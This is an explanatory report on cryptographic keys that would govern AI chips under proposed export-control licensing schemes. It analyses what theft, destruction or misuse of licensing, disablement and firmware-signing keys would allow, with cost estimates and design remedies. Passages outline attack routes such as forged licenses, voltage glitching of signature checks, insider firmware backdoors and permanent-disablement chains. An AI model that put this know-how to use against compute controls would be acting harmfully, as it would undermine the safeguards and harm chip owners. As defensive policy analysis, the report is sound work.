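# Theft or compromise of AI chip governance keys as a single point of failure

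## What are AI chip governance keys, and do any exist today?

An AI chip governance key is a secret cryptographic key used to sign messages that control whether, or under what rules, an AI chip may run. AI chips are the processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their export since October 2022, and some researchers have proposed building enforcement into the chips. Under some proposals, a chip works only while it holds a license, a small signed message that authorizes it to do a set amount of work. Under others, it stops when it receives a signed order. In both cases, control over the chip depends on control over the key, which is a number short enough to copy onto an index card. Anyone with a copy can use it, so one theft could compromise every chip that accepts the key, making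 it a single point of failure.

As of December 2026, nobody is known to have deployed chip licensing for AI governance at scale, so the discussion of licenses below relies on published designs and calculations based on them. But one kind of governance key is already in daily use. Chip makers use it to sign the low-level software that their chips load.

### Signatures, trust anchors and secure boot

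A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys: a private key, which the holder keeps secret, and a public key, which the holder publishes. Software combines a message with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. In the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used scheme, the private key is a whole number *d* and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, the sum of *d* copies of a fixed point *G* on a curve. Shortcuts make it fast to compute *Q* from *d*, but nobody has published a practical way to compute *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer at the key sizes in use. A large enough quantum computer could do it.

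A successful signature check shows only that someone with the private key signed this exact message. It doesn't show who signed it or whether they had any right to the key.

A chip that checks signatures needs a stored public key to check them against, called its trust anchor. The trust anchor need not be secret, but it must be hard to change, because an attacker who could replace it with their own public key would not need to steal a private key. Designers therefore put the trust anchor in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, or in signed software.

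Secure boot is the most familiar use of signing keys. The hardware checks the maker's signature on the firmware and does not start if the check fails. Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads when it powers on, before anything the customer installs. Old firmware with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so makers add rollback protection, a one-way counter that records the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. Once the factory or the owner raises the counter, earlier versions no longer load.

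### A license in firmware

Aarne and colleagues and Kulp and colleagues had already proposed "offline licensing", in which a chip needs an up-to-date license but no permanent connection to the authority that issues it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, turned that idea into a concrete procedure, simple enough that a firmware update might deliver it to chips already sold. The license is a small file. It holds a device ID, a license ID and a number of permitted clock cycles, along with the regulator's signature over all of it. The chip then works through these steps:

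1. After secure boot, or when its last allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for a license.
2. It compares the device ID in the license with its own. Without this step an owner could run thousands of chips on one license.
3. It compares the license ID with the highest one it has used so far. Unless the new ID is larger, the license does not count.
4. It confirms that the allowance is reasonable (a negative number, for instance, is not) and checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which sits in the firmware.
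5. If everything fits, the chip records the license ID in memory that an attacker cannot easily alter, and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step. If it finds no fresh license, it reports an error and computes nothing.

This procedure is a dead man's switch, in which a chip stops by itself when no valid license arrives. The regulator turns a chip off by declining to sign its next license rather than by sending a stop order.

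How quickly that works depends on the size of the allowance. Petrie's example license permits 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last about 571,000 seconds, or 6.6 days, at 1.75 GHz, a plausible speed for a data-center chip. If the regulator stopped signing, busy chips would halt within a week, unless their owners had saved up licenses. Signing takes little work, since a million chips running around the clock need fewer than two signatures a second and the regulator can prepare licenses in advance.

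The chip's limited memory, however, favors longer licenses. The safest place to record used licenses is the same one-way fuse memory that holds the firmware counter, and Petrie guesses that it has tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each license uses one bit and lasts 6.6 days, a hundred bits last about 22 months. Making them last five years would require licenses of about 18 days, which would make the off-switch correspondingly slower. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a request containing random data each time it boots, and that the regulator sign that particular request.

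He estimated that a proof of concept would take roughly three months to develop and a more robust version roughly six. He acknowledges that this is an outsider's estimate, since the relevant details of the chips' architecture are not public. He also acknowledges a larger weakness, which is that the mechanism remains exposed to physical attack without new hardware.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

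An attacker with laboratory equipment needs to defeat the firmware check in only one place per chip. To make this harder, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks among each chip's ordinary logic. Each block would perform a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or routing data, and would stop performing it without authorization. To use a chip without authorization, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

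Each block powers on with an allowance of zero. It generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number, which the chip sends to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer signs a license valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each authorized operation until the block halts again. Each new nonce invalidates all earlier licenses, so the block doesn't need to record which ones it has used.

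An ECDSA checker takes about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then use only about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on a chip the size of an H100.

The burden falls instead on the authorizer, who cannot prepare a license in advance for a nonce that does not yet exist. In sizing the nonce, Petrie assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, and two licenses per block per day. That makes two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. (His printed total of 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> licenses over five years fits ten thousand blocks per chip, which would raise the rate tenfold.) Designers might find a way for one signature to cover many nonces. As the paper describes the scheme, though, the licensing key cannot be kept offline, because machines need it to sign licenses day and night.

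Petrie would also move the trust anchor, hardwiring the public keys into each block as mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern itself. The chip then holds no secret for an attacker to extract, and nobody can replace the keys, by accident or on purpose. This also prevents the regulator from replacing them, which it may one day have good reason to do.

He also recommends mixing in blocks that work differently, in case ECDSA fails. One variant uses a 256-bit key shared by the block and the authorizer. Another uses no cryptography. Its block contains 10,000 secret bits, and a valid license must supply the 50 bits that the nonce selects. After about a hundred licenses, an eavesdropper could know half the secret. Guessing the remaining 25 or so bits of a new license would take about 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second. Both variants require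 the authorizer to keep a copy of every block's secret, so a thief would target that database as well as a signing key.

### Which keys there are, and who would hold them

Four kinds of key matter in these systems. The first three in the table are governance keys in the strict sense, because the chip acts on signatures made with them. The chip uses the fourth, the attestation key, to sign a report about itself that the regulator relies on.

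| Key | What its signature does | Likely holder | In use in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing key | Lets a named chip, or one fresh request, do a set amount of work | A regulator, or several states together | Not for AI governance |
| Disablement key | Orders chips to slow down, stop or shut down permanently | A regulator, or the chip maker on its behalf | No known case on AI chips |
| Firmware-signing key | Decides which firmware a chip will load | The chip maker | Yes |
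| Attestation key | Vouches for one chip's identity and software | Each chip holds its own; the maker keeps the public halves | Yes, on recent Nvidia data-center chips |

Petrie's 2024 paper doesn't specify which regulator should control the licensing key, but it argues against letting chip makers decide who gets a license, because they might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. Chip makers could still deliver approved licenses from their existing servers. The 2025 paper mentions domestic regulators, or countries that are party to an international agreement, as options.

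Neither design needs a disablement key. Petrie's reason is that an off signal will not reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. Disablement keys are for schemes meant to stop a chip immediately, without waiting for a license to expire, or to work without licenses.

Attestation keys play a supporting role by signing a chip's reports about its own state. Before issuing more licenses, a regulator can require a signed report showing whether the chip has raised its firmware counter or whether its owner is hoarding unused licenses. Each chip has its own key, so losing one key compromises only that chip's reports.

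In the 2024 design, the chip maker's firmware-signing key gives more control over the chip than the regulator's licensing key, even though the regulator has the higher legal authority. The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, and only the chip maker's signature on that firmware protects it from alteration. Anyone with the firmware-signing key could therefore sign a version that contains a different public key or omits the license check, and the chip would load it. The licensing key gives no such control over the firmware. Even if the regulator protected its own key perfectly, it would still depend on a chip maker such as Nvidia to protect the firmware-signing key.

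The 2025 design hardwires its anchors in mask ROM, which firmware cannot rewrite, so the firmware-signing key should no longer be enough to unlock a chip. The key might still be enough to stop one, because outgoing nonces and incoming licenses could pass through an ordinary microcontroller, and blocks that receive no licenses halt.

### What exists in December 2026

The key at the top of the 2024 hierarchy is already in use. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists secure boot with code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. He infers that the chip has every hardware feature he rates as highly important for offline licensing, though he could not tell how much fuse memory remains free. Nvidia has also already restricted its own products, limiting cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021. Petrie considers this probably harder than licensing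 because the mechanism had to distinguish one kind of workload from another.

Some chip features are also licensed commercially. Intel On Demand, introduced with Intel's 2023 Xeon server processors, let customers pay after purchase for a signed file that activated accelerators already built into the chip. This is similar in principle to a governance license, but the stakes are much lower because a Xeon without the file still runs as an ordinary processor, while an AI chip under offline licensing wouldn't run at all without its license.

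The governance tools actually deployed for AI chips have focused on locating them. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, the company made it compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer cloud firms that mostly rent out AI chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server telemetry and communication delays. Because no signal travels faster than light,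 a reply that arrives within one millisecond came from at most 150 kilometers away. This check is only as reliable as the proof that the right chip sent the reply, which attestation keys are meant to provide. None of these accounts describes an ability to halt a chip.

American law was moving in the same direction, but the Chip Security Act had not been enacted by the first week of December 2026. The bill dates from May 15, 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Senator Jim Banks was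 still urging the Senate to pass the package in remarks his office released on December 6 (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

The act would not create a licensing key. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Negotiators may have changed details since. The mechanism can be as low-tech as a periodic on-site audit or a reliable company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, or it can be a location check in which the chip responds to a trusted server. The Secretary decides which mechanisms are acceptable. The requirements do not apply to chips inside the United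 States.

The same text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area), or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. On a plain reading, the Secretary has no duty to demand these features but is not forbidden from doing so. The projected budget is consistent with this reading. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would take ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031 for writing rules, handling export paperwork and preparing reports. That sum does not include a signing service for a million chips.

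Industry has disputed whether even the location checks are feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own people had said in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) repeated his account. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds, which is better evidence of feasibility than either statement, at least for customers who cooperate.

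If the Chip Security Act ever leads to a legal requirement for something closer to chip licensing, it will probably be through its provision for "enhanced" mechanisms. Under the committee's text, the Secretary would have two years to assess, among other things, methods of preventing unauthorized use of chips, and then "may" require whatever seems appropriate within up to two more years. The original 2025 bill allowed one year for the assessment and made the follow-up mandatory, according to Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer who compared the two texts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

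## What could a thief do with a stolen licensing key?

A thief who copies a licensing key can sign licenses for every chip that trusts it. In his 2025 paper, Petrie writes that this would allow "unlimited valid licenses" and bypass the off-switch completely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licensing as a way to pause AI development worldwide, also lists license forgery as a major enforcement risk. Even an expert could not tell a license signed with the stolen key from the regulator's own, because the only difference is that the thief had no authority to sign it.

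### Why the chip accepts a forged license

A thief can satisfy every check in Petrie's 2024 procedure. Owners can read the device IDs of their own chips because they need them to apply for licenses. The thief picks a license ID higher than any the chip has used and copies the regulator's usual allowance. The signature is valid because the thief made it with the regulator's private key.

Evidence that a license was issued with a stolen key has to come from outside the chip, because the license file doesn't record the facts that distinguish theft from lawful issue, such as whether an official approved the application. A chip could in principle check the regulator's records before accepting a license, but offline licensing is meant to work without a permanent connection, and whoever holds a smuggled chip controls its connection anyway.

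### Files in advance or a signing service

With the numbered licenses of the 2024 design, the thief can produce years of licenses in one sitting. A chip running continuously at 1.75 GHz for five years goes through about 2.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> clock cycles, which would require 276 licenses of the size in Petrie's example. At roughly 100 bytes each, they would fill about 28 kilobytes per chip. Once the thief had handed over the files, he or she would no longer need the key, and the chips' owners would need no further contact with anyone.

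The chip's small memory for recording used licenses gives little protection against a stolen key. If the memory has room for a hundred licenses and the firmware caps how much running time each one grants, nobody can run the chip for longer than a hundred times the cap. But the regulator must set the cap high enough for lawful owners to use their chips for a full working life, so the thief's customers can do the same.

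The nonces in the 2025 design prevent signing in advance, so whoever holds the key must keep answering requests for as long as the chips run, and must answer for every block again whenever a chip loses power. At the rate Petrie assumes, a cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 230 signatures a second, which one server could supply. But the key has to sit on a machine that the chips' owners can reach. A thief with several customers must either run a service for all of them or give each a copy of the key and lose control of it.

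The two designs differ most when an intruder can use a key without copying it. If someone could make the regulator's signing machine sign anything for one weekend, numbered licenses would let them obtain years of permission for every chip whose ID is on the list. With nonces, they could obtain only answers to that weekend's requests, and at two licenses a day the chips would stop within about half a day of continuous use. This holds only if the circuit fixes the size of each allowance. If the license could set it, the intruder would request an enormous allowance, which would last until the next power cut.

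Nonces do little more than inconvenience a thief who has a full copy of the key. To limit the damage more directly, Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key frees only one batch. This helps little if the regulator keeps all the keys in the same place. He also suggests mixing several kinds of security block on each chip, because a stolen key would satisfy only the blocks that trust it.

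### How many chips would the key unlock?

A stolen licensing key would be useful only to people who already hold chips that require licenses and cannot get licenses legally. Today's smuggled chips run without a license, so a key would add nothing to them. Chips that need no license would also remain in use for years after licensing began. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect large stocks of such chips to exist even if every new data-center chip had to carry a control mechanism.

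Past smuggling gives a sense of scale. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a median estimate that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of the chips were more powerful than an H100, so the median corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. The estimate combines alleged cases of diversion with evidence from China's resale market. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter is detected.

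Later reports support both lower and higher counts. Epoch's list of cases includes 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. He also cites a report that a single network moved about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Some of those may be the same chips.

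Suppose all 466,000 chips had required licenses and been smuggled anyway. The chips would stop working once the regulator refused to renew their licenses, but a stolen key would let them all run again. The largest case in Epoch's table, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro, involves about 80,000 chips and $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 per chip. The 240,000 chips in Grunewald's account cost about the same each. At that price, the key would restore the use of about $14 billion worth of hardware, with a range of $6.5 billion to $34 billion across Epoch's 90 percent interval for the number of chips.

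That figure is probably too high for the first day after a theft. Fewer people would smuggle chips that stop working within a week, so there would be fewer smuggled chips to reactivate with a stolen key than without licensing. The number would then grow as buyers learned that the chips worked again.

### Paying once or paying per chip

Instead of stealing the key, an attacker could try to defeat the chips themselves. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which proposes a tamper-resistant security processor for AI chips, lists theft of authorization keys as a separate route alongside physical tampering, firmware flaws and factory backdoors. Petrie and Aarne note that getting around licensing by physical means might require modifying thousands or millions of chips. The total time and money needed would depend on how much of each a single chip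 takes, how often a modification succeeds, and how much suitable equipment the attacker has.

Stealing a licensing key has a one-time cost *F*, and using it on each additional chip costs almost nothing. If the thief's side holds *N* chips, the theft costs about *F*/*N* per chip, which falls as *N* grows. A physical attack instead costs *c* for every chip, plus the research needed to develop it. Ignoring the research, key theft is cheaper whenever *c* is greater than *F*/*N*.

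No one knows what *F* would be for a well-guarded key. A generous figure is $1 billion, the budget of the clandestine project that is the main adversary in Petrie's 2025 design. Spread over 466,000 chips, that is about $2,100 each. A physical method that ruined one chip in five would waste an average of $6,200 of hardware per attempt, so it would cost more per chip than obtaining the key, even before labor and equipment. A physical method could also be slow. If each chip needed a full day on a specialized machine, a hundred machines would take almost 13 years to process all the chips.

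Stealing the key is less worthwhile for a small fleet. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. At 10,000 chips, a theft that costs $1 billion works out to $100,000 per chip, about three times the chip's price. Someone who wants to run a few hundred chips would do better to attack the hardware, unless the key is badly guarded.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar view of physical attacks by sorting adversaries into tiers. Companies dodging the rules would mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded criminal or other private groups could disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use, though only on selected chips. States could edit circuits with ion beams, but Ansari judges it economically implausible even for them to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari sees a greater danger in a state adding a backdoor during design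 or manufacturing, because it spreads through a whole production run. A stolen key, like such a backdoor or a firmware flaw that works on every chip, lets an attacker compromise many chips with one success, but it doesn't require a defect in the chips.

Physical attacks may be cheap against the 2024 firmware design. In the most common one, which Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker replaces the firmware and jolts the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can then wrongly pass. If engineers could build this attack into a small add-on circuit, *c* might fall below $2,100, and few people would bother to steal the key. The thousands of separate blocks in the 2025 design are meant to prevent this attack. If they succeed, stealing the key becomes the best remaining option, so better physical protection makes it more important to protect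 the key.

### Back to a world without licensing

A chip running on a forged license performs as it would without a licensing mechanism. The license doesn't give the thief access to the chip's data, and the regulator can still sign licenses for lawful owners. The direct effect of the theft is therefore to end the benefit of licensing, leaving those it was meant to restrict in the same position as if they had smuggled chips that needed no license. The theft doesn't undo any benefit licensing provided before then.

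In the numbered design, a thief could also stop someone else's chip from accepting genuine licenses. The chip rejects any license ID that is not higher than the last one used, so the thief could sign a license for that chip with the highest possible ID and a tiny allowance. If the thief got that file onto the victim's machine, the chip would use up the allowance and then refuse every genuine license. Designers could prevent this by limiting how far the ID may jump at once. The main nonce design keeps no record of the last ID, so a forged license can only add to a block's allowance.

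The more important exception arises when governments allow more exports because they trust the licenses. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that licensing might let chip makers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. After a theft, those buyers can run all the chips they hold. They end up with more than they would have had without licensing only if the chips exported because officials trusted licensing outnumber the chips that licensing deterred smugglers from moving.

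Recent exports to China show how widely *E* could vary. In January 2026 the United States began to allow case-by-case sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025. Suppose *S* is 466,000 and licensing had deterred half of the smuggling. If trust in licensing had led to 40,000 extra exports, a theft would leave restricted buyers with 273,000 working chips, well below the 466,000 they would have had without licensing. With a million extra exports, they would have 1.23 million, about 2.6 times as many as without licensing.

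The million-chip case probably overstates the harm. Some legal purchases would replace smuggled ones. The US government also approved the H200 sales without any licensing on the chips, so a government that exports chips with licensing might have exported them without it. Buyers of the exported chips would already have had permission to use them before the theft. The regulator would lose the ability to withdraw that permission, which matters only if it later wants to do so.

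Governments that trusted licenses might also drop inspections. As Rehman points out, on-site audits are optional under the Chip Security Act, so a technical location check could similarly replace them. Ansari warns that policies which ignore adversaries can create a "false sense of security" and delay stronger alternatives.

Inspections are valuable here because they do not depend on the key, so a forged license would not affect their results. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed raised the alarm by comparing the chips it could find with the chips Megaspeed had imported. With random sampling, inspectors need to check only a small part of a large fleet. If an owner has diverted 1 percent of the chips, an inspector who looks for 300 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

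Aarne and Petrie recommend keeping a registry of chips and inspecting them at random, alongside any control built into the hardware. They would drop the registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, the mechanism could always block violations, and chips without the mechanism posed no concern. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when governments first rely on such devices. A stolen licensing key would break the second condition even if the hardware were flawless.

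## Why is a stolen disablement or firmware-signing key more dangerous?

A stolen disablement or firmware-signing key is more dangerous than a stolen licensing key because it can stop the chips of owners who have broken no rule, permanently in some designs. A stolen licensing key mainly helps people who already hold restricted chips and hardly affects lawful owners. Firmware-signing keys are already in use, but no AI chip is known to respond to a remote stop order, so the argument about disablement keys is based on published designs and calculation. In April 2026, Ansari still rated both hardware off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development.

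### Stop orders, missing licenses and bad firmware

A regulator could stop a chip by sending it a signed order or, with a dead man's switch, by not signing its next license. Anyone who can sign firmware could also install a version that keeps the chip from running.

A disablement key works best against lawful chip owners, whom a regulator has least reason to stop, and this makes its theft more dangerous. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes expiring licenses as the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block a stop order. A smuggler would block the order, but a lawful cloud company keeps its chips connected so customers can reach them, which lets the order through. Lawful owners could filter out forged orders too if they heard of the theft in time, but a thief who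 sent every order at once would not give them that time.

By contrast, each signature made with a licensing key adds permission to run, so a thief with a copy of the key has almost no way to take permission away. The exception is the forged license with a very high ID, which designers can block. The regulator can still sign licenses after the key is copied, so an attacker who wants to stop chips has to prevent the regulator from using the key.

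### Destroying the key or blocking its use

Petrie lists key deletion as a separate attack in his 2025 paper. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing key, the chips would stop working permanently, because their public key is hardwired. Under his 2024 firmware design, the chip maker could instead sign new firmware containing a new public key, and the outage would last until the firmware was tested and installed.

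His remedies for deletion are encrypted backups in several distant places, hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing the key) and strict control of physical access. Backups protect against destruction, but each one gives a thief another target. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year and a 1 percent chance of being destroyed, with each event independent of the others. With three copies, the chance of all three being destroyed falls to one in a million, but the chance that a thief gets at least one rises to about 3 percent. The risks may not be independent in practice, since one malicious insider might be able to reach all three copies. Encrypting the backups makes them less useful to a thief, but if the decryption key is lost, the regulator cannot use any of them.

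An attacker can also cut the connection between the chips and the signing service without compromising the key. Petrie would make licenses last long enough for engineers to restore communication by another route, for instance several days. In an emergency, staff could send requests and licenses by satellite or carry them on storage devices.

A courier could carry the license requests and replies on a memory stick. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, so a site with 10,000 chips would send out 100 megabytes of requests. If each chip has a thousand security blocks and each block needs a 64-byte signature, the replies come to 640 megabytes. The courier has to get back before the allowances run out, and the chips must stay powered until then, or the licenses will no longer match their nonces.

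At the two licenses per block per day that Petrie assumes, however, the courier would have only about half a day. Week-long licenses would give the courier more time and let lawful owners keep using their chips for longer during an attack on the regulator. They would also cut the ordinary signing load for a million chips from about 23,000 signatures a second to about 1,650. But the regulator might then have to wait a week for an offender's chips to stop.

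A regulator that refuses to sign causes the same outage as an attacker who prevents it from signing. Ansari therefore thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would give whoever controls it "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject.

### What an outage would cost

If every license lasts *L* days and renewals are spread evenly over time, the time left on a chip's license when signing stops is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*. After *t* days, the chips that had less than *t* days left have stopped working, which is a fraction *t*/*L* of the fleet. With seven-day licenses, that is about 14 percent of chips after one day, 43 percent after three, and all of them after seven.

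Because the dark fraction starts at zero and grows steadily, the early losses are small. A fleet of *N* chips loses *N* × *t*<sup>2</sup>/(2*L*) chip-days in the first *t* days, up to *t* = *L*, and *N* chip-days every day after that. If a stop order reaches every chip, the fleet loses *N* chip-days a day from the start.

Rental prices give a rough value for that time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, an hour on one H100 rented for $2.74 according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the transaction price, a million H100s would rent for about $66 million a day.

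| Length of outage | Share of chips dark at the end, seven-day licenses | Rental value lost, seven-day licenses | Rental value lost, stop order to all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | $4.7 million | $66 million |
| 3 days | 43% | $42 million | $197 million |
| 7 days | 100% | $230 million | $460 million |
| 30 days | 100% | $1.74 billion | $1.97 billion |

For an outage that ends within a day, the stop order costs 14 times as much, but after a month the difference is small. Losing newer chips would cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 in late November. At that price, a stop order on a million B200s would cost about $228 million on the first day.

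The true cost could be well above these figures. Rental prices would probably jump if a million chips were disabled, and businesses that depend on the chips would lose more than the rent. But some chips sit idle part of the time, which would reduce the loss.

The licensing figures also hold only if power is steady. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. An attacker who blocked the signing service and then cut a data center's power could disable the whole site at once, unless the chips had spare numbered licenses in memory.

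Recovery also takes time, because restarting a million chips with a thousand blocks each takes a billion signatures. A service that signs 23,000 a second would need about 12 hours. A service built only for the ordinary load of seven-day licenses would need another full week, so a regulator that chose longer licenses would still need spare signing capacity. With numbered licenses, the regulator could avoid most of this delay by signing a reserve in advance and storing it safely.

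If the chips never restart, the owners' loss is the price of new ones. Replacing a million chips would cost $31 billion at about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the largest smuggling case discussed earlier. Manufacturers also could not deliver them all at once.

### How a stop order could become permanent

The closest worked-out comparison is an attack on smart electricity meters. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010), written when governments were beginning to require meters with a remote off-switch, describes an attacker who takes over the central control system and orders tens of millions of meters to cut the supply. The attacker then orders the meters to change their cryptographic keys to values the utility does not know, so the utility cannot send a valid order to restore power. Electricians have to visit each home to bypass the meter, and replacing all the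 meters takes years.

This attack was hypothetical, but the researchers Vazquez Vidal and Garcia Illera later found a meter that would have made part of it possible. Dark Reading's *Smart Meter Hack Shuts Off The Lights* reports that the model, apparently common in Spain, had the same pair of encryption keys in every unit. Anyone who extracted the keys from one meter could send shut-off orders to the others. A chip that checks public-key signatures avoids this weakness because it holds no key that can sign an order.

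An AI chip would be open to the same two-step attack if a signed message could replace its trust anchor. Petrie and Aarne describe a design close to this. Their security processor would accept rule updates only with enough approvals from designated parties, and they note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. An attacker who got one malicious update approved could therefore lock out everyone who had approved the earlier ones.

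Some designs also include a way to destroy a chip. Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that can permanently disable the chip when someone breaks into it, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues mention that if a hostile government seizes a chip, the data it needs to boot could be wiped. A sensor inside the enclosure can trigger the destruction without a governance key. If designers also let a signed remote order trigger it, a thief with the disablement key could destroy chips without going near them.

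### The firmware-signing key can do both

A thief with a firmware-signing key could use it like a stolen licensing key, by signing firmware that omits the license check, or like a stolen disablement key, by signing firmware that stops the chip. Owners who want to escape licensing will install the thief's firmware themselves, but to sabotage other people's chips, the thief also needs a way to deliver it, such as the maker's update servers or administrator access to each data center. Sabotage would spread only as fast as owners installed the update, which could be slower than a stop order sent to every chip at once.

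Malicious firmware could do lasting damage, however. If it pushed the one-way rollback counter to its highest value, none of the maker's existing releases would load. The maker could sign a new release with the highest version number, but could no longer use the counter to block flawed ones. Under Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware could also burn every fuse reserved for recording used licenses, leaving no room to record another. If it corrupted the data needed for booting, the owner might have to send the chip back for repair. These are inferences from the published design.

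An attacker may not need to copy the key. Petrie points out that an attacker could get an employee of the chip maker to add a backdoor to the firmware or produce a modified version of it. The chip maker's own systems might then sign that firmware with the real key.

Rejecting AI chip licensing would not remove this risk, because Nvidia already signs the H100's firmware. A fair estimate of the danger of licensing should therefore count only the risk it adds.

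Licensing in firmware would increase the risk from a stolen firmware-signing key in two ways. It would give smugglers, whose chips need no license today, a reason to want the key. It might also speed up the installation of malicious updates. Petrie suggests making the licensing firmware a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, and owners who must install updates promptly have less time to test them on a few chips first. The 2025 design, with its hardwired keys, would remove the smugglers' motive but not the risk of sabotage.

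### How the compromises compare

The table includes destruction of the licensing key because the harm is so different from that of theft.

| Compromise | Who is harmed | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing key stolen | The regulator, and the people its rules protect | As fast as owners load forged licenses | Low, because the chips run normally | The chips keep running until they stop trusting the key | Licensed chips in restricted hands |
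| Licensing key destroyed or blocked | Lawful owners | Gradual, over one license period | High once renewals fail | Full if signing resumes; none if every copy is gone and the public key is hardwired | All chips that need licenses |
| Disablement key stolen | Mostly lawful owners with connected chips | As fast as the network carries the orders | None before the orders, high afterward | Good for a temporary halt, poor if an order can destroy the chip | All chips the orders reach |
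| Firmware-signing key stolen | Either group, depending on the thief's aim | As fast as the thief or the owners install the firmware | Low for unlocking, high for sabotage | May require physical repair | All chips that trust the key, licensed or not |

Sabotage would be easier to notice than forged licenses, but the first sign that a disablement key had been stolen could be the outage itself. That makes the key attractive to someone who wants to save it for a war.

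### Limiting what a stolen key can stop

The simplest protection is to have no disablement key. Smugglers can block stop orders, and a regulator that needs a lawful owner to shut down chips can usually order the company to do so. A disablement key only adds speed against connected owners who won't comply, which seems a small gain for the risk. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that remote enforcement "may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high", and that it should focus on specific cases, such as those where rapid enforcement is especially valuable.

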